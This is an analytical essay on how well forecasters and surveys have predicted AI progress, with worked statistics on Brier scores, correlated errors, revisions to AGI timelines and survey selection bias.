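The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Epoch AI concludes that the median respondent got the first two right and underestimated the last. The median forecasts have a Brier score of (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to conclude much. A question about persuasion never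 resolved, because OpenAI dropped that category from its ratings in April 2025.

An older tournament on Metaculus shows a similar divide between benchmarks and other measures. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away and prize money for accurate forecasters. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Taken together, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, but only because opposite errors offset each other. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Opposite errors about conflicts and elections can offset each other in a calibration curve in the same way.

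Prieto questioned whether all the overestimated quantities were closely related to AI progress. One computing measure covers the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, many of which run scientific simulations rather than train AI. The number of papers published in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the results describe how forecasters saw AI in the early 2020s.

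Prieto suggested, with these reservations, that AI might be advancing quickly on tests while its effects on the world lagged behind. The AI Digest results for 2025 fit that idea on public opinion but contradict it on revenue. Revenue grew faster than people expected, while benchmark scores rose about as fast as expected.

### Compared with simple rules

XPT provides the toughest comparison with a baseline. The institute scored participants against a "no change" rule and a rule that extended the current trend, and the typical individual beat neither. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, enough to move someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

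Some of that gain follows mathematically from using the median forecast, which is never in the bottom half for accuracy on any question. Few people can match that over 38 questions.

The participants failed to beat simple rules across all 38 questions combined, but many of those questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, for which simple rules work well. On the AI benchmarks, "no change" must have been less accurate than the typical forecast, because record scores can't fall and the outcomes were higher than people expected. The trend rule may have done better than the participants on AI, but the institute's summary doesn't give separate results by subject.

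Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters on the AI benchmarks and were closer to the truth, but perhaps experts are simply more hopeful about their own subjects, and in AI the hopeful forecasts happened to be better. On climate technology, the experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, and they were less accurate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected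 machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The evidence from Metaculus is weaker because the baselines were easier to beat. In Prieto's analysis, a forecast scored zero if it did no better than spreading the probability evenly over every value the question allowed. The crowd averaged 0.70 on the tournament's questions and 2.17 on all numerical questions on the site. About 70% of its forecasts scored above zero. Prieto concluded that the crowd "narrowly beats chance".

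That description of Metaculus's AI record was already disputed. An analysis from March 2023, which Prieto summarises, had found that the crowd's Brier score was worse on a set of AI questions than on the site's questions as a whole. Metaculus replied with a review of all 152 of its resolved AI questions. It argued that the Brier score of 0.237 then in circulation came from a small subset of the 64 yes-or-no questions, and that the score for all 64 was 0.207. A separate forecast that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.182.

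| Metaculus AI questions (lower is better) | Yes-or-no questions | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd's median forecast | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Forecast weighted by past accuracy | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The right-hand column shows a version of the Brier score for numerical forecasts, which splits each forecast into a long series of yes-or-no forecasts ("below 10?", "below 20?" and so on) and averages their Brier scores. The baseline is 50% for yes-or-no questions and an even spread for numerical ones. The crowd improved on the baseline by 17% on yes-or-no questions and 44% on numerical ones.

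Metaculus was right to use the full set of questions, and 0.207 is better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time, but that baseline is easy to beat. If 30% of the questions resolved as "yes", someone who answered 30% every time would score 0.21, almost the same as the crowd. Metaculus also calculated that even a perfectly calibrated crowd giving the same probabilities would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a fair defence of the crowd's calibration, but it also confirms that many of its probabilities were too close to 50% to be very informative. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.091 on Maheshwari and Goel's larger set of questions about all subjects.

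Metaculus and Prieto disagreed mainly about how to describe the crowd's performance on AI questions. Both published enough detail to show that the crowd had some knowledge of AI, but less than it had of other subjects. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder than most, which may be true.

### One year or three?

| Exercise | Horizon | Questions resolved | Direction of error on AI | Against a baseline |
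|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Up to about 3 years | 38 of 172, all subjects | Benchmarks too low | Median did not beat the trend, all subjects combined |
| Metaculus tournament, graded 2023 | 6 months to over 6 years | 69 of 111 | Benchmarks too low; computing power and papers too high | Slightly better than an even spread |
| All Metaculus AI questions, graded 2023 | Varied | 152 | Not tested | Better than 50% or an even spread |
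| AI Digest survey for 2025 | About 1 year | 10 of 11 | Benchmarks close, more often too low; revenue too low; public concern too high | Beat "no change" on benchmarks and revenue, lost on public concern |
| LEAP, since 2025 | Months to decades | Early checks only | Too low so far, as early checks usually are | None |

The forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead were good, and those up to three years ahead were poor. A longer horizon probably makes forecasting harder, but we can't tell how much from these exercises, because they also involved different people at different times. XPT closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, while AI Digest's respondents had seen two more years of rapid progress. Prieto found no relationship between horizon and accuracy in the Metaculus tournament, and LEAP's experts were badly wrong about programming scores only a year ahead.

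The respondents' general outlook may matter as much as the horizon. AI Digest attracted people who expected rapid progress, and half of them forecast HLMI by 2030. In 2026, LEAP's median expert expected that most of the panel would not agree that AGI existed until 2050, if ever, although LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work. When AI keeps exceeding expectations, people who always expect fast progress will look well informed whether or not they know more than others.

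Questions on which progress was slower than expected help separate knowledge from optimism. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 ranked entrants in the 2025 survey. They did especially well on Cybench, where AI beat the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose less than the median forecast. Always guessing high would have helped them on Cybench but hurt them on public concern. These are only three people and a handful of questions, but their results suggest some skill.

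The accurate benchmark forecasts in this survey give little reason to think that HLMI is on track for 2030, the respondents' median date. The AI Futures Project says they would "naively" suggest this, but respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks at least as well as those who expected it sooner.

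## What can be learned while most AI questions remain unresolved?

Economists in the Philadelphia survey get new outcomes every quarter and people who bet on basketball get them every night, but AI forecasters mostly have to wait longer. Three years after XPT, only 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the next batch comes due in 2030. Some of the most important forecasts, such as the date for HLMI, could remain unresolved for decades. Anyone who grades AI forecasters now can therefore assess only a small part of their record, and which part depends on when the grading is done.

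### The same forecasts, graded three times

We can tell that a forecast was too early once its date passes without the event, but we can tell that one was too late only when the event happens. Until then, it looks like any other open forecast. Suppose a panel predicts how many years AI will take to reach ten milestones, and AI reaches all ten within twelve years.

| Milestone | Forecast | Arrival | Error | Error comes to light |
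|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 1 | Year 4 | 3 years too early | Year 1 |
| B | Year 2 | Year 7 | 5 years too early | Year 2 |
| C | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years too early | Year 3 |
| D | Year 7 | Year 11 | 4 years too early | Year 7 |
| E | Year 8 | Year 12 | 4 years too early | Year 8 |
| F | Year 6 | Year 5 | 1 year too late | Year 5 |
| G | Year 8 | Year 5 | 3 years too late | Year 5 |
| H | Year 9 | Year 4 | 5 years too late | Year 4 |
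| I | Year 10 | Year 6 | 4 years too late | Year 6 |
| J | Year 11 | Year 6 | 5 years too late | Year 6 |

The panel has no overall bias, because five of its dates are too early by a total of 18 years and five are too late by the same total. But the measured bias depends on when the forecasts are graded.

| Graded at the end of | Known to be too early | Known to be too late | Undecided | Average error on milestones reached |
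|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 | None reached |
| Year 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1.9 years too late |
| Year 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

After three years, the panel seems to have overestimated AI progress, because three of its forecast dates have passed and AI has reached none of the milestones. After six years it seems too cautious, and after twelve it seems unbiased, although none of the forecasts has changed. With different numbers, the panel could have seemed too cautious first.

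Two careful graders can also disagree on the same day. At the end of year 6, one might check the four forecasts whose dates have come (A, B, C and F) and find three of them too early. Another might check the forecasts for the seven milestones that AI has reached and find five of them too late. The sizes of the errors are misleading too, because the error of a forecast that is too early keeps growing until the event happens, while the full error of one that is too late is known as soon as the event happens. The forecast for B is one year out at the end of year 3 but ends up five years out.

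Two real graders disagreed in a similar way in autumn 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website's scorecard of prominent predictions, had settled five of its eleven forecasts by 4 September. One had come true. The other four had named dates that were too early, such as the end of 2025 for AI smarter than any human. That is a success rate of 20%. But the site rated three of the six open forecasts as "on track", and the rate would rise to 50% if those three settle next and all come true.

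Seven weeks later, Todd (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd's evidence includes forecasts for the end of 2026 or later that AI had already exceeded. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may prove too high, but nobody can confirm that until the year ends. The two graders also looked at different people. Todd makes an exception for the heads of AI companies, who were somewhat too optimistic, and three of the Ledger's four failures come from them.

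Long-range forecasts are even harder to fault. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, which asked 123 people when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Six said within 10 years, three said 11 to 25 years, 14 said 26 to 50 years, 50 said more than 50 years and 50 said never. If today's AI still falls short of that description, then after twenty years only the six who said "within 10 years" are known to be wrong. The 50 answers of "never" can't be confirmed at any date, and only a machine that meets the description could refute them.

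A forecast that puts an event too late can seem reasonable until the event happens. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. For nearly two years, nobody could show that this was wrong. Then, in autumn 2026, AI solved such a problem with human help, which made the median about 28 years too late, unless the survey's wording rules out that help.

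### Twenty questions with the information of two

Many of the questions that do resolve depend on the same developments, and a standard formula shows how much this reduces their value as evidence. If n errors are unrelated and each has variance v, their average has variance v/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger:

variance of the average = (v / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

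The effective number of independent questions is the number of unrelated questions whose average error would have the same variance:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Twenty questions with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as about 1.9 independent questions (20/10.5). Adding more questions hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 in this case.

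| Questions | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The correlation that matters is between forecasters' errors on different questions. If everybody correctly expects rapid progress, many milestones will arrive together without surprising anyone. But if language models improve faster than forecasters expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low.

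Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of twenty milestones a 50% chance. If the milestones are unrelated, AI will reach 16 or more of them only about 0.6% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the forecaster was too cautious. If the milestones have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, a standard model of related events (the beta-binomial) raises the chance to about 32%. AI is equally likely to reach four or fewer, so the forecaster will look badly wrong nearly two thirds of the time despite being perfectly calibrated.

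The same thing can make a whole group look wise. Suppose optimists give each of the twenty milestones a 70% chance and pessimists give each 30%. If one breakthrough delivers all twenty, the optimists' Brier score is 0.09 and the pessimists' is 0.49. If the breakthrough doesn't come and AI reaches none, the scores are reversed. Either way, a reader sees twenty results in favour of one group, although all twenty depended on a single breakthrough.

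Todd's explanation for being too cautious fits this pattern. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and Todd's forecasts often lay halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, which made many of the forecasts too low at the same time. If the two trends were equally likely, a forecast halfway between them was reasonable, even though it was bound to be too high or too low on every benchmark.

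Surveying more people doesn't solve this problem. Grace and colleagues had nearly four times as many respondents in 2023 as in 2022, and they attribute the narrower margin of error around their HLMI forecast to the larger sample, not to growing agreement. The larger survey measured researchers' opinions more precisely, but those opinions still concern a single event, and the researchers could all be wrong about it together.

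Errors in different years are more informative than many errors in the same year, because the later forecasts could take the earlier surprises into account. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. Unbiased forecasters whose errors were independent from year to year would underestimate progress four years in a row only one time in sixteen. But "every year" is too strong, because AI Digest's respondents forecast the benchmark scores for 2025 quite closely. Alexander also reports that some experts don't think forecasting AI is a special problem.

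### Judging forecasts by how they change

Forecasters leave some evidence about their quality before any outcome arrives, because they change their minds. A person who says today that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, but expects to say 60% next year, should say 60% now. In symbols, if p₁ is today's probability and p₂ is next year's, then

p₁ = expected value of p₂, given what the forecaster knows today

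Sound probabilities can rise or fall a long way when news arrives, but nobody should be able to predict the average change in advance. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If a forecaster has raised the same probability year after year, and an observer could have predicted the next increase, the forecaster probably gave too little weight to what was already known.

This property limits how often sound forecasts can move a long way. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10%, and let q be the chance that the forecast ever reaches 50%. In those cases the event should happen at least half the time, so its overall chance must be at least q × 50%. Since the overall chance is only 10%, q can't be more than 20%. A rise from 10% to 50% is therefore somewhat surprising in a sound forecaster, but far from proof of a mistake.

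In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use the same property to detect people who change their minds too much. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). For a sound forecaster, the average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty. A question that starts at 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25, so its movement should average 0.25 by the time it resolves. A single swing from 25% to 75% produces that much movement on its own.

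Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to Good Judgment Project data from more than 3,000 forecasters on nearly 300 geopolitical questions, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have. The test is less suitable for predicted AI dates that shift steadily in one direction. They note that other tests detect this kind of drift better, and that a single series of very small changes can never fail theirs.

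Dates are also harder to judge than probabilities, because a sound forecaster's median date can move predictably. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 2060 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2030, and that next year's research will show which. The median today is 2060. Next year it will be either 2060 or 2030, with an average of 2048, so the forecaster should expect it to move 12 years earlier on average, even without having made a mistake.

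A correct forecast can also move predictably later. If a machine has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, the median arrival date is always between 13 and 14 years away, so it moves a year later with each year that the machine doesn't arrive. The forecast is still exactly right, though critics may joke that the machine is always 14 years off.

Forecasting the chance of arrival by a fixed year avoids both problems. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) uses such probabilities to check whether successive forecasts change as they should. In the example of 2030 and 2060, the chance of AGI by 2040 is 40% today and will become either 100% or 0%, so its expected value is still 40%. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) shows how to test whole probability distributions using only the revisions.

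The probability that AGI arrives by a fixed year should fall slightly as time passes without AGI or news that it is closer. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives within ten years is 40%. After one year without AGI, the chance that it arrives by the same deadline is 37%. In the 5% of cases where AGI arrives that year, the probability rises to 100%, which keeps the average at 40%. So forecasters who raise the probability of AGI by a given year, even though it hasn't arrived, need new evidence to justify the increase.

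### What the revisions to AGI dates show

| Series | Dates given |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, HLMI | 2061 (in 2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) |
| AI researchers, full automation of labour | 2136 (in 2016), 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023) |
| Metaculus, AGI | About 2070 (in 2020), 2030 (early 2025), 2033 (February 2026), 2032 (March 2026) |
| LEAP experts, AGI | 2050 (in 2026) |

The researchers' forecast date for HLMI did not drift steadily: it barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one. Two revisions are also too few to establish a pattern, since two changes in random directions would both be towards earlier dates a quarter of the time. The date for full automation of labour, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, first moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier.

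In their 2012–2013 survey, Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as machines that carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical human, a much easier standard than the later surveys used. Their survey is sometimes put at the start of this series. Its median date was 2040, so including it makes the HLMI date move 21 years later before coming forward again.

The 13-year change was probably a real change of opinion. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues, up from two in 2022, but researchers from the new venues held similar views. Question wording had a large effect. Researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point for HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the combined forecast in 2022. The exact size of the change is less certain. Grace's team fitted a curve to each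 researcher's answers, averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

Researchers who had not foreseen ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, were right to change their minds. But any part of the revision that reflected milestones AI had reached before the 2022 survey was overdue, because researchers could have known about those milestones in 2022.

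The surveys also contain an inconsistency that is visible before any outcome is known. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do nearly every occupation, yet the 2023 survey's dates for these two milestones are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. They mention that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, and that the other question came after several about particular jobs. If the two questions are about much the same event, at least one of the dates is wrong by decades.

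Metaculus users revise their forecasts continually. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that their median forecast in 2020 put AGI 50 years away. A stored copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) from early 2025 shows a median of April 2030. The date then moved later, to 2033 by February 2026, and a copy on Longterm Wiki from March 2026 shows September 2032. If the crowd had simply been slow to accept that AI was advancing quickly, the date should have kept moving earlier.

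The median's long fall from 2070 to 2030 is harder to interpret. It looks like slow learning, but it could also reflect several separate surprises, and the crowd itself may have changed. 80,000 Hours suspects that people with an unusual interest in AI are more likely to answer this question. If more of them joined over time, the median could have moved without anyone changing their mind.

LEAP avoids that last problem by returning to the same people. Its eighth wave, published in June 2026 under a title about updated timelines, gave a median AGI date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. But the Forecasting Research Institute describes only one question in that wave as a repeat. The question was how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an example of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average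 rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. A single small revision after a period of rapid progress is weak evidence about whether they tend to react too slowly.

The 2050 date is also a conditional median. It assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who gave both of these answers would put the overall chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Placing 2050 next to the researchers' 2047 therefore makes the two groups look closer than they are, and their definitions also differ.

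*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and argues that agreement between independent methods makes the evidence stronger. But these methods aren't independent, because the people behind all of them saw the same new AI systems. If the errors of any two methods have a correlation of 0.5, three methods provide only as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

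### When a revision is a fair response to news

A revision is easier to defend when forecasters can name the news behind it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates for advanced AI had become only slightly earlier. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027. Until then, even the most optimistic of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

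The news was recent and unexpected, which could justify a large revision, but only to forecasts of events it bears on. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected that METR's estimate concerns the automation of AI research, whereas the team had also given a 35–65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all mental work by the end of 2027. People who expect a long delay between those two steps learned little about that delay from METR. By this argument, the revision may be sound for AI research but too large for everything else.

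*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters behave the same way, their predicted dates will move too much after each new benchmark result and too little after a major event like the release of ChatGPT. Further movement in the same direction after such an event would then be a sign of underreaction, unless later news explained it.

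If forecasters repeatedly revise their forecasts in the same direction, that is a reason to ask what changed each time. The pattern is most worrying when they cite no new evidence, or cite evidence that was available before their previous forecast. It is least worrying when each revision follows a separate surprise, although a long series of surprises in the same direction suggests a flaw in how they expect AI to progress.

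### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust about the long run?

One purpose of XPT was to see whether people who forecast the next few years well hold different views about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with the risks they assigned to various catastrophes by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

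The best short-run forecasters didn't lean clearly towards either high or low estimates of long-run risk, so a reader can't settle the argument about that risk by siding with them. This is useful to know because both sides might otherwise have claimed the better record.

Short-run forecasting skill may still carry over to longer periods, even if short-run accuracy doesn't correlate with beliefs about 2100. The institute compared the two, but nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are accurate. Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 5%. The accurate short-run forecasters all say 5%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 1% and the other half say 9%. Both groups average 5%, so accuracy and belief are uncorrelated even though skill has carried over perfectly.

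The comparison could also have missed a modest relationship. Luck in the short-run scores weakens any correlation with them, multiplying it by the square root of their reliability. In the earlier worked example, twelve questions had a reliability of 0.2, so 38 questions would have a reliability of 0.44. A true correlation of 0.2 would then appear as about 0.13, below the roughly 0.15 needed for statistical significance with 169 participants. The related questions in XPT would weaken the observed correlation further.

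The choice of questions also affects which group looks more accurate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists in XPT were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about long-run threats, especially from AI. The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI benchmarks but worse on climate technology. A writer who counted only the AI questions could therefore present the more pessimistic group as the better forecasters, while one who counted only climate technology could present the superforecasters as better.

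Even the AI results give the experts uncertain support. If XPT's four main AI outcomes were unrelated, the experts' probabilities would make all four together about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would. Someone who initially considered the two groups' views of AI progress equally likely to be right should then be about 98% confident in the experts' view. If one surprise produced all four outcomes, comparing only each group's lowest probability (8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters) lowers the ratio to about 3.7 and the confidence to about 79%. Both confidence figures concern how fast AI improves on tests. To estimate the risk of human extinction, a forecaster also has to judge whether people will be able to control advanced AI and how they will use it, which benchmark results do not settle.

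Debate hasn't settled the disagreement either. Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing the best arguments, barely changed either side's views.

The questions that resolve in 2030 will allow a better test, because the institute can then check whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would hardly distinguish the groups, since the superforecasters gave it 99% and the experts 91%.

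## Which AI forecasts get reported, and which way does that tilt the record?

Readers see forecasts only from the AI experts who replied to a survey, reduced to a figure or two and often retold in a summary or news article. Once the forecast date has passed, they may also see a grade from someone who chose to assess the forecast. Before the outcome is known, nobody can pick out the forecasts that will turn out right, but selection can still change what experts seem to have predicted. Afterwards, graders and journalists can favour the successes or the failures.

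### Who answers

Grace's team heard back from 21% of the researchers they contacted in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues note that this is normal for a large survey of specialists. But a normal response rate can still produce a misleading average if the people who reply think differently from those who don't:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

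Suppose that 15% of the people contacted reply, and that the other 85% would have put HLMI ten years later on average. The published average is then 8.5 years earlier than the average for everyone contacted. Surveying more people at the same response rate doesn't shrink the gap, because it depends only on the response rate and how much the two groups differ.

Nobody knows what the silent researchers would have said, but Grace's team could check who they were. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they looked up 399 randomly chosen non-respondents to the 2016 survey. The non-respondents had more citations on average (about 4,500 against 2,700) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6). Among the researchers who did reply, neither citations nor seniority predicted when they expected HLMI, so these differences probably did little harm. (Murphy and colleagues describe the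 later journal version of the survey as finding that less senior and less cited researchers expected HLMI sooner, but the 2017 analysis doesn't support that.)

Forecasts varied far more with where researchers had studied. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those whose first degree was from North America. About 31% of respondents and 34% of non-respondents had studied in Asia, so correcting for this difference would probably have made the combined date only a year or two earlier.

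In 2023 the team offered participants $50, after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. They also kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't attract people with strong views. They found no sign of bias large enough to change the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. That suggests enthusiasts didn't dominate the survey, but also that most of the forecasts came from people who hadn't thought extensively about the question.

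One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online summary of the 2023 results, was still worried about non-response and suggested offering about 4,000 randomly chosen researchers around $100 each to take part. At a 35% response rate, the payments would have totaled about as much as the actual survey's, and the sample would have been half the size but probably more representative.

LEAP's organisers wanted prominent experts whom policymakers might consult, and drew up lists of about 4,000.

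| Field | People listed | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| AI policy | 881 | 96 | 11% |

The panel also includes people the invited experts recommended. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible, compared with 14% of the people invited. Their broad definition of such ties counts anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents.

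The organisers corrected for this by giving some answers more weight than others. Suppose people with Effective Altruism ties give an event a 40% chance and everyone else gives it 20%. If the first group makes up 28% of respondents, the plain average is 25.6%. Reducing that group's weight to 14% lowers the average to 22.8%. Reweighting hardly changed LEAP's actual results. It can only correct for characteristics that the organisers measured. If the company staff who replied were less excited about AI than their colleagues who didn't, giving their answers more weight would not correct for that difference.

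Even this check is impossible for surveys that anyone can join, because nobody has a list of the people who saw the invitation and ignored it. AI Digest's survey for 2025 was open to all. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the survey as a way to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated AI research leads to a surge in AI capabilities. The survey attracted people who expected rapid progress, so their good benchmark forecasts for a fast year may make AI experts in general look better than they were. The same self-selection would have made experts look worse in a slow year.

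### Which number gets quoted

In 2016 Grace's team asked most researchers about HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and others about full automation of labour, which is defined by occupations. The combined forecasts gave dates of 2061 and 2138. (Grace and colleagues later gave the second date as 2136, perhaps because the abstract of the 2017 paper rounds a wait of 122 years to 120.)

AI Impacts published the plain medians behind these dates, before any curve-fitting:

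| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 | 10% |
| The job of AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| Every occupation | 90 | 0.01% |

The two columns come from different respondents. Those who gave probabilities thought machines were a thousand times as likely to be able to do every task within 20 years as to be able to do every occupation. In both columns, respondents also put AI that can do every task ahead of AI that can do the job of an AI researcher, which makes no sense if that job consists of tasks.

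The 2017 abstract gives both dates, but a writer who quotes only one can change how accurate the researchers appear. If machines reach both milestones in 2040, the forecast for tasks (HLMI) will be 21 years too late and the forecast for occupations 98 years too late, so quoting only the HLMI date would make the researchers look more accurate. If neither milestone arrives before the 2100s, the date for occupations will look better.

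### A predicted vote, reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

The survey had instead asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

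A blogger set out the problem more fully a few weeks later (titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*). Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has probability p. If it happens, a share a of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, a share b will choose it anyway. The share the expert should expect is

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

With numbers close to titotal's, an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects a to be 85% and b to be 20% should answer 35%. An expert who expects the same a and b but answers 23% must think rapid progress has only about a 5% chance. The answer is certain to match the expert's probability only if the panel will be unanimous and correct, so that a is 100% and b is zero.

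If the experts understood the question, the 23% probably overstates how likely they thought rapid progress was. If they misread it as a request for their own probability, the institute's original description happened to be right. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted to misreading it. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and titotal suspects that many others misread it too, so nobody can now tell what the 23% measures.

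Bouchard also argued that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, including household robots that load dishwashers, and that this might have pushed respondents towards faster forecasts. A LEAP report co-author replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The institute asked about votes because it pays for accuracy, and anyone can count the panel's answers, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that the report's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence and didn't depend on this question. titotal accepted both points but would have also asked for the experts' own probabilities.

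By 2 December, about three weeks after publication, the institute had changed the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* said that the experts gave rapid progress "only a 23% chance of actually happening", and a copy of the report on another website still calls the figure a chance. The error hasn't affected how accurate the experts look, because the question doesn't resolve until 2030. It would be a mistake to grade the 23% as a probability then, because the institute never asked the experts for one.

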